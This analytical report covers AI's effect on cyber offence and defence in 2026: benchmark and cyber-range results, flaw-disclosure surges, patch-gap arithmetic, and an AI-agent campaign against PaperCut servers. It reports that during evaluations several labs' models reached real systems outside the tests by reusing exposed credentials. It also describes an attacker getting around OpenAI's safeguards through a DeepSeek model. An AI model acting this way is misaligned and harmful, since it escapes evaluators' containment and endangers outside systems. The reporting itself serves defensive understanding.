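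### How fast models are improving at attack

The security company Irregular tests how well models find new flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on the company's FrontierCyber benchmark.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The older model did slightly better on hard tasks than on easy ones, so the difficulty labels are a poor guide to what is difficult for a model. The gain between models is clearer, with the average success rate rising from 27% to 59% on a separate test of complete attacks, in which a model has to plan, adapt and recover from failed steps.

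AISI measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, the institute estimated that this length doubled every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February 2026 AISI had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. At that rate, task length grows almost sixfold a year instead of nearly threefold, and later models have surpassed the projection.

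Much of AI's skill in software security is useful to both attackers and defenders, since both need to find flaws. Models' scores on CyberGym, a benchmark of finding flaws, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Maintainers used to get mostly worthless reports from language models and now get good ones.

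### Attacks on a hardened network

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into by itself. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended range. AISI then built harder ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved the hardest of them, Zero Energy, in every completed run.

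Zero Energy, a cyber range that AISI built with the security company SpecterOps, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the network keeps corporate, management and research systems in separate domains, signs or encrypts internal traffic, and runs software on each machine that blocks malicious programs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in. The model started on one machine with no login credentials and had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

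Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the run counts and costs.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Besides applying known techniques, the two successful models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

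A misconfigured router made the test easier by letting the models send traffic that appeared to come from inside the network. They could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones, like an intruder who already has a foothold. Nobody was monitoring the network for intrusions either. The median run lasted 15 hours, which would give a security team many chances to notice something odd and disconnect a machine, but the test did not measure how often a team would do so. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and one important Windows protection, and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onward. However, AISI calls the result a lower bound, because better tools, a larger budget or a human partner could improve it.

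Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) criticizes press coverage that compared the fastest attack, which took just over five hours, with the five months AISI spent building the range. Building a network and breaking into it are different jobs, so the ratio means little. To measure an offense-defense slope, AISI would have to harden the same network by several known amounts and record the resources an attack requires at each level. The next version of the range will instead separately test attacks that start outside and inside the network, which should show how much the router error mattered.

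If attacks are cheap, owners can also test their own systems cheaply. A company could pay a few hundred dollars to have a model attack its network and find routes in, though the company would still have to close those routes itself.

### More reports than repairs

The discovery of software flaws sped up in 2026. Researchers and companies disclosed 5,045 flaws in January and 10,740 in August, according to Google figures reported in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026). By mid-November the year's total had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025, according to a count by the security company VulnCheck reported in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026). VulnCheck says that researchers found most of these flaws with the help of AI.

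Software makers have also sped up repairs. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI could transform cyberattacks and defenses within months. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that software makers then issued patches at record rates over the summer. Open-source projects, which often depend on a few volunteers, have a very different patching record.

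Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let selected companies and open-source projects search important software for security flaws with its Mythos model. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself, reports the flaws it finds to the maintainers, and keeps a public ledger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) analyzed the ledger as of the beginning of November, and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported on the analysis.

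| Entries in Anthropic's ledger | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings | 37,966 |
| Marked as duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |

Since early September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. Even at the average pace since April, about 31 fixes a month, maintainers would need 13 years to get through the 4,866 open reports.

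That calculation is too pessimistic because the ledger omits many repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger covers only Anthropic's own reports to open-source projects. When partners such as Microsoft or Cisco use the same model to find flaws in their own products, their patches are not recorded there. Some maintainers may also fix a flaw long before anyone marks it as fixed. But unless those recording delays are very long, the number of open reports is growing much faster than the number of repairs.

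Human review is the bottleneck even before a report reaches a maintainer. By early October, Anthropic had reviewed by hand only about 6,000 of its 29,000 candidate flaws. It then launched a free scanning service that open-source projects can choose to join. VulnCheck objects that this shifts the checking to maintainers. It notes that the curl project, which makes a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

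### Whether the supply of flaws is running out

If more search favors attackers first and defenders later, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, then who benefits now depends on what share of vulnerabilities defenders have already found. Duplicates, a rough indicator of that share, make up 4.4% of Anthropic's ledger, below the rediscovery rates of 8% to 22% in older studies of browsers and other software. Taken at face value, the lower rate would mean defenders have found only a small part of the total.

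The figure is probably too low, because someone usually has to review a finding to recognize it as a duplicate, and most entries have not been reviewed. If all 1,654 duplicates came from the roughly 6,000 reviewed findings, the share would be about a quarter. Some of the duplicates may also be flaws that Anthropic's own scans found twice, which would not be evidence about other searchers.

The pace of discovery has not fallen either. Anthropic added about 5,000 findings a month from April to early September and about 6,000 a month in the following two months. If the supply of undiscovered flaws were shrinking, the same effort should eventually produce fewer findings, but Anthropic may have kept up the pace by searching more projects with better models. Repeated scans of one program would be a better test, especially if each scan used a stronger model and the maintainers first fixed everything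 the previous scan had found.

### The patch gap

The patch gap is the time between when a flaw becomes known or exploitable and when it is repaired on the systems in use. A campaign against PaperCut, a print management program, shows how attackers can use this gap. PaperCut's maker issued emergency patches on August 27, 2026, for two flaws that attackers were already exploiting, according to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*. A different campaign began four days later, and GreyNoise, a company that observes attackers through its own network of sensors, published a timeline of it.

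| Time since the attacker began work | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Downloads PaperCut's advisory and the program's versions from before and after the patch |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | Compares the two versions and develops exploits |
| 1 hour 25 minutes | Has a list of 462 servers that may be vulnerable |
| 3 hours 55 minutes | Breaks into the first real server |
| 6 hours 15 minutes | Has full administrative control of that victim's network |
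| 17 hours 45 minutes | Launches hundreds of AI agents, which break into 11 organizations in 26 seconds |
| 49 hours | Breaks into the last of at least 440 servers |

A patch can help attackers because the differences between the old and new versions show which code the maintainer changed, and therefore roughly where the flaw is. Installing the patch protects against that flaw, but anyone who hasn't installed it now faces attackers who know what to look for. AI models are good at this kind of comparison. Greig reports that Google's analysts think exploitation grew in 2026 mainly because attackers quickly turned known, patched flaws into attacks, not because of a surge in flaws that only attackers knew about.

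A simple formula shows what faster attackers gain. If an attacker needs a time E to build an exploit after the patch appears, and the owner takes a time I to install the patch, the owner is exposed for

I − E

or not at all if I is smaller than E. The figures below are illustrative.

| Time to build an exploit | Exposure if the owner installs after 35 days | Exposure if the owner installs after 2 days |
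|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 5 days | None |
| 4 hours | 34.8 days | 1.8 days |
| 10 minutes | 35 days | 2 days |

When attackers took a month to build an exploit from a published patch, an owner who waited five weeks to install the patch was exposed for only a few days. If building the exploit takes four hours, the owner is exposed for almost the whole five weeks. Cutting that time to ten minutes adds less than four hours of exposure, because the attacker can't start before the patch is published. Once exploits take only hours to build, building them faster hardly helps the attacker, but each day sooner that the owner installs the patch removes a day of exposure.

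Attackers already exploit software flaws quickly. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that figure from the security company Rapid7. In November 2026, VulnCheck set up decoy servers running OpenEMR, an open-source medical records system. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting five newly catalogued flaws within 24 hours.

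### What still stopped the PaperCut attacker

The PaperCut attacker often got no further than breaking into a server. The attacker collected login credentials from 280 of the 440 servers but gained full administrative control at only 12 organizations, partly because the attacker didn't follow up on every victim. Ordinary precautions also helped. A web firewall blocked at least one attack, and one of the three routes to full control worked only where the victim had not patched flaws from 2021. Keeping up with earlier patches can therefore limit the damage when an owner misses a new one.

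OpenAI's safeguards didn't prevent the campaign. The attacker used OpenAI's Codex software to organize the work of AI agents, but connected it to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Attackers can also wait for open-weight models to catch up with closed ones. In 2025, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best closed models on the AI Security Institute's cyber tests. The institute later found a smaller gap, though it cautions that open models may not match more recent jumps in ability as quickly.

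### The danger of hurried repairs

Installing every patch immediately would close most of the gap, but, as Anderson noted, a patch can stop a critical system from working. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, gives the example of a patch that takes down the VPN a company's staff use to reach its network from outside. Martin reports that Chismon thinks some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched fix that shut down the company's computers.

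A system's owner has to weigh the risk of patching too quickly against the risk of waiting. Suppose a hurried patch has a 1% chance of taking down an important system for a day, and a two-week delay has a 0.1% chance of leading to a break-in. Waiting is then sensible unless a break-in would do more than ten times as much harm as the outage. If attackers become five times as likely to strike within those two weeks, waiting is sensible only if a break-in would do less than twice as much harm. Faster attacks therefore push owners to accept more outages, which harm defenders even if no attack succeeds.

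Owners can reduce this loss by deciding which patches are urgent. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, argues that security teams need to know not only a flaw's severity score but also whether attackers are using the flaw, whether their own systems are exposed and how much the business depends on those systems. Setting priorities this way could avoid much urgent patching, because attackers exploit about 1.4% of disclosed flaws, according to VulnCheck data reported by Loupia, although nobody knows in advance which ones they will exploit.

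### Why exploited flaws doubled and attacks did not

The share of flaws that are exploited has stayed steady at 1.4% while the total number of flaws has doubled, so the number exploited has roughly doubled too. By VulnCheck's figures, the number is about 1,400 for 2026, up from fewer than 700 for 2025. Google's count is much smaller, presumably because Google requires stronger evidence, but it is also rising. Google found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports growth of almost 100%, a figure that also comes from Google.

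Yet in late September, Martin wrote that nobody had observed a rise in cyberattacks comparable to the record pace of patching.

These statements are compatible because they are about different quantities. An exploited flaw is counted once, whether an attacker uses it against one server or 440. If a criminal group that breaks into ten companies a month gets twice as many flaws to choose from, it may use twice as many and still break into ten companies. To attack more companies, the group may need more people to sort stolen data, negotiate ransoms and move the money. AI can help with some of this work, but a longer list of flaws does not. The PaperCut attacker, for example, broke into far more organizations than it fully exploited.

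Counts of exploited flaws also depend on who is monitoring for attacks. VulnCheck's OpenEMR decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws in 23 days, from only 12 internet addresses. None of those flaws appeared on the US government's list of exploited flaws. If security companies deploy more decoys, they will record more exploited flaws even if attackers' behavior doesn't change.

A steady share is still bad for defenders in one respect, because the share should have fallen as the total grew if AI had mostly found obscure flaws that no attacker would bother with. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that half of the flaws AI discovers let an attacker run code remotely on someone else's machine, which is among the most useful things a flaw can allow.

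So far, though, attackers seem to exploit AI-found flaws somewhat less often than other flaws. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) put the share exploited at 1% in July. By November, attackers had exploited two (0.5%) of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck had identified as found by Anthropic. Maintainers may have had time to prepare patches for these flaws before they became public. Many of the flaws are also recent, and attackers may not have exploited them yet, so the percentages could rise.

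The number of published exploits is a poor guide to what attackers can do. VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed over 17,800 exploits and write-ups by mid-August 2026, a pace about 40% above the previous year's. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, explains that many supposed exploits on code-sharing sites are now AI-written, and that the team most often rejects entries because they contain no exploit code. Such entries waste defenders' time without helping anyone break in.

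### Weaknesses that no patch can remove

Some flaws are in the mathematics rather than the program. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public, and they are withholding their methods.

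Maintainers have to replace cryptographic methods that have a mathematical weakness, because correcting a line of code can't fix them. The replacement is post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of standards designed to withstand quantum computers. These standards rest on different mathematics and don't have the same weaknesses. Every organization that relies on the older methods has to find where it uses them and switch. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish several years from now but have moved their deadline to the first half of 2027. Organizations with older equipment and smaller budgets will probably take longer, so this patch gap could last for years.

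Migration may also come too late to protect some information. If the weaknesses affect encryption, an attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them once the method for breaking them is known. The companies have not said which algorithms are vulnerable, so outsiders can't judge how serious the risk is.

Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. In this case defenders seem to have moved first, and the companies have restricted access to the findings. But two companies made such discoveries separately within months, even if they didn't find the same weaknesses, which suggests that a third company with similar models could too. Once an organization has switched to the new standards, finding more weaknesses in the old mathematics doesn't help an attacker against its new systems. More search would then favor the defender, if the new standards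 survive the same scrutiny.

### Who gains for now, and who may gain later

In September 2026, Chismon argued more broadly that AI helps attackers more for now. Martin reports that the argument begins with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face technical problems while defenders face political ones. An attacker's tool gets a clear signal of success when an exploit works, and automated systems improve quickly with such a signal. A defender often can't tell whether an action has prevented anything.

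A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but defenders act on live systems, where a bad firewall rule can stop a business from working. Chismon therefore thinks a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, which slows defenders down. The NCSC suggests that organizations start with low-risk uses, such as summarizing threat reports, and judge further automation partly by how easily they could reverse a mistake.

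Chismon's argument applies best to defending a live network. Defenders searching for flaws get the same clear signal as attackers, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. DARPA's contest and Anthropic's ledger suggest that defenders can automate this search very well. The signal is less reliable for repair, since some patches passed tests without removing the flaw, and it is weakest for deciding whether to shut down a server that may have an intruder on it. By this reasoning, AI speeds up the defender's search at least as much as the attacker's, but repair and shutdown decisions hold the defender back.

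Companies can shorten the delay by installing some patches automatically, keeping a way to undo them, and testing changes on a copy of the system first. The NCSC is building Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. In *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, the AI Security Institute and the NCSC also expect AI to help defenders harden systems and detect threats. Chismon accepts that such tools could be valuable, but says nobody has yet made autonomous defense safe enough to rely on.

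CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, finds no single answer to whether AI will favor offense or defense, because attackers and defenders have many different goals and AI can change each contest differently. For example, a company that uses AI may have fewer connections to monitor, but the AI may itself be vulnerable, and it may concentrate enough information or control to become an attractive target. Removing manual controls can also make it harder for the company to keep operating during an attack.

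According to CSET, defenders could gain more than attackers if AI can reliably do the tasks that now overwhelm defenders, and if defenders can keep up with the faster discovery of flaws and methods of attack. They could then use their ability to delay and obstruct intruders. The PaperCut campaign supports the claim that defenders can obstruct intruders, since most victims lost a server without losing their whole network. The backlog in open-source projects suggests that many defenders aren't yet keeping up with the discovery of flaws.

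Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, told Computer Weekly that keeping the balance between attackers and defenders will take sustained effort and good policy over many years. For now, Martin worries most about powerful tools reaching people who never had them before. Even if AI helped every existing attacker and defender equally, more attackers would mean more attempts against organizations that have not improved their defenses.

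The case for a lasting defender's advantage depends on removing software flaws faster than programmers add them. That would make exploits scarce, but attackers could still use stolen passwords and careless configuration. During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests. In most cases, according to Martin, they got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.
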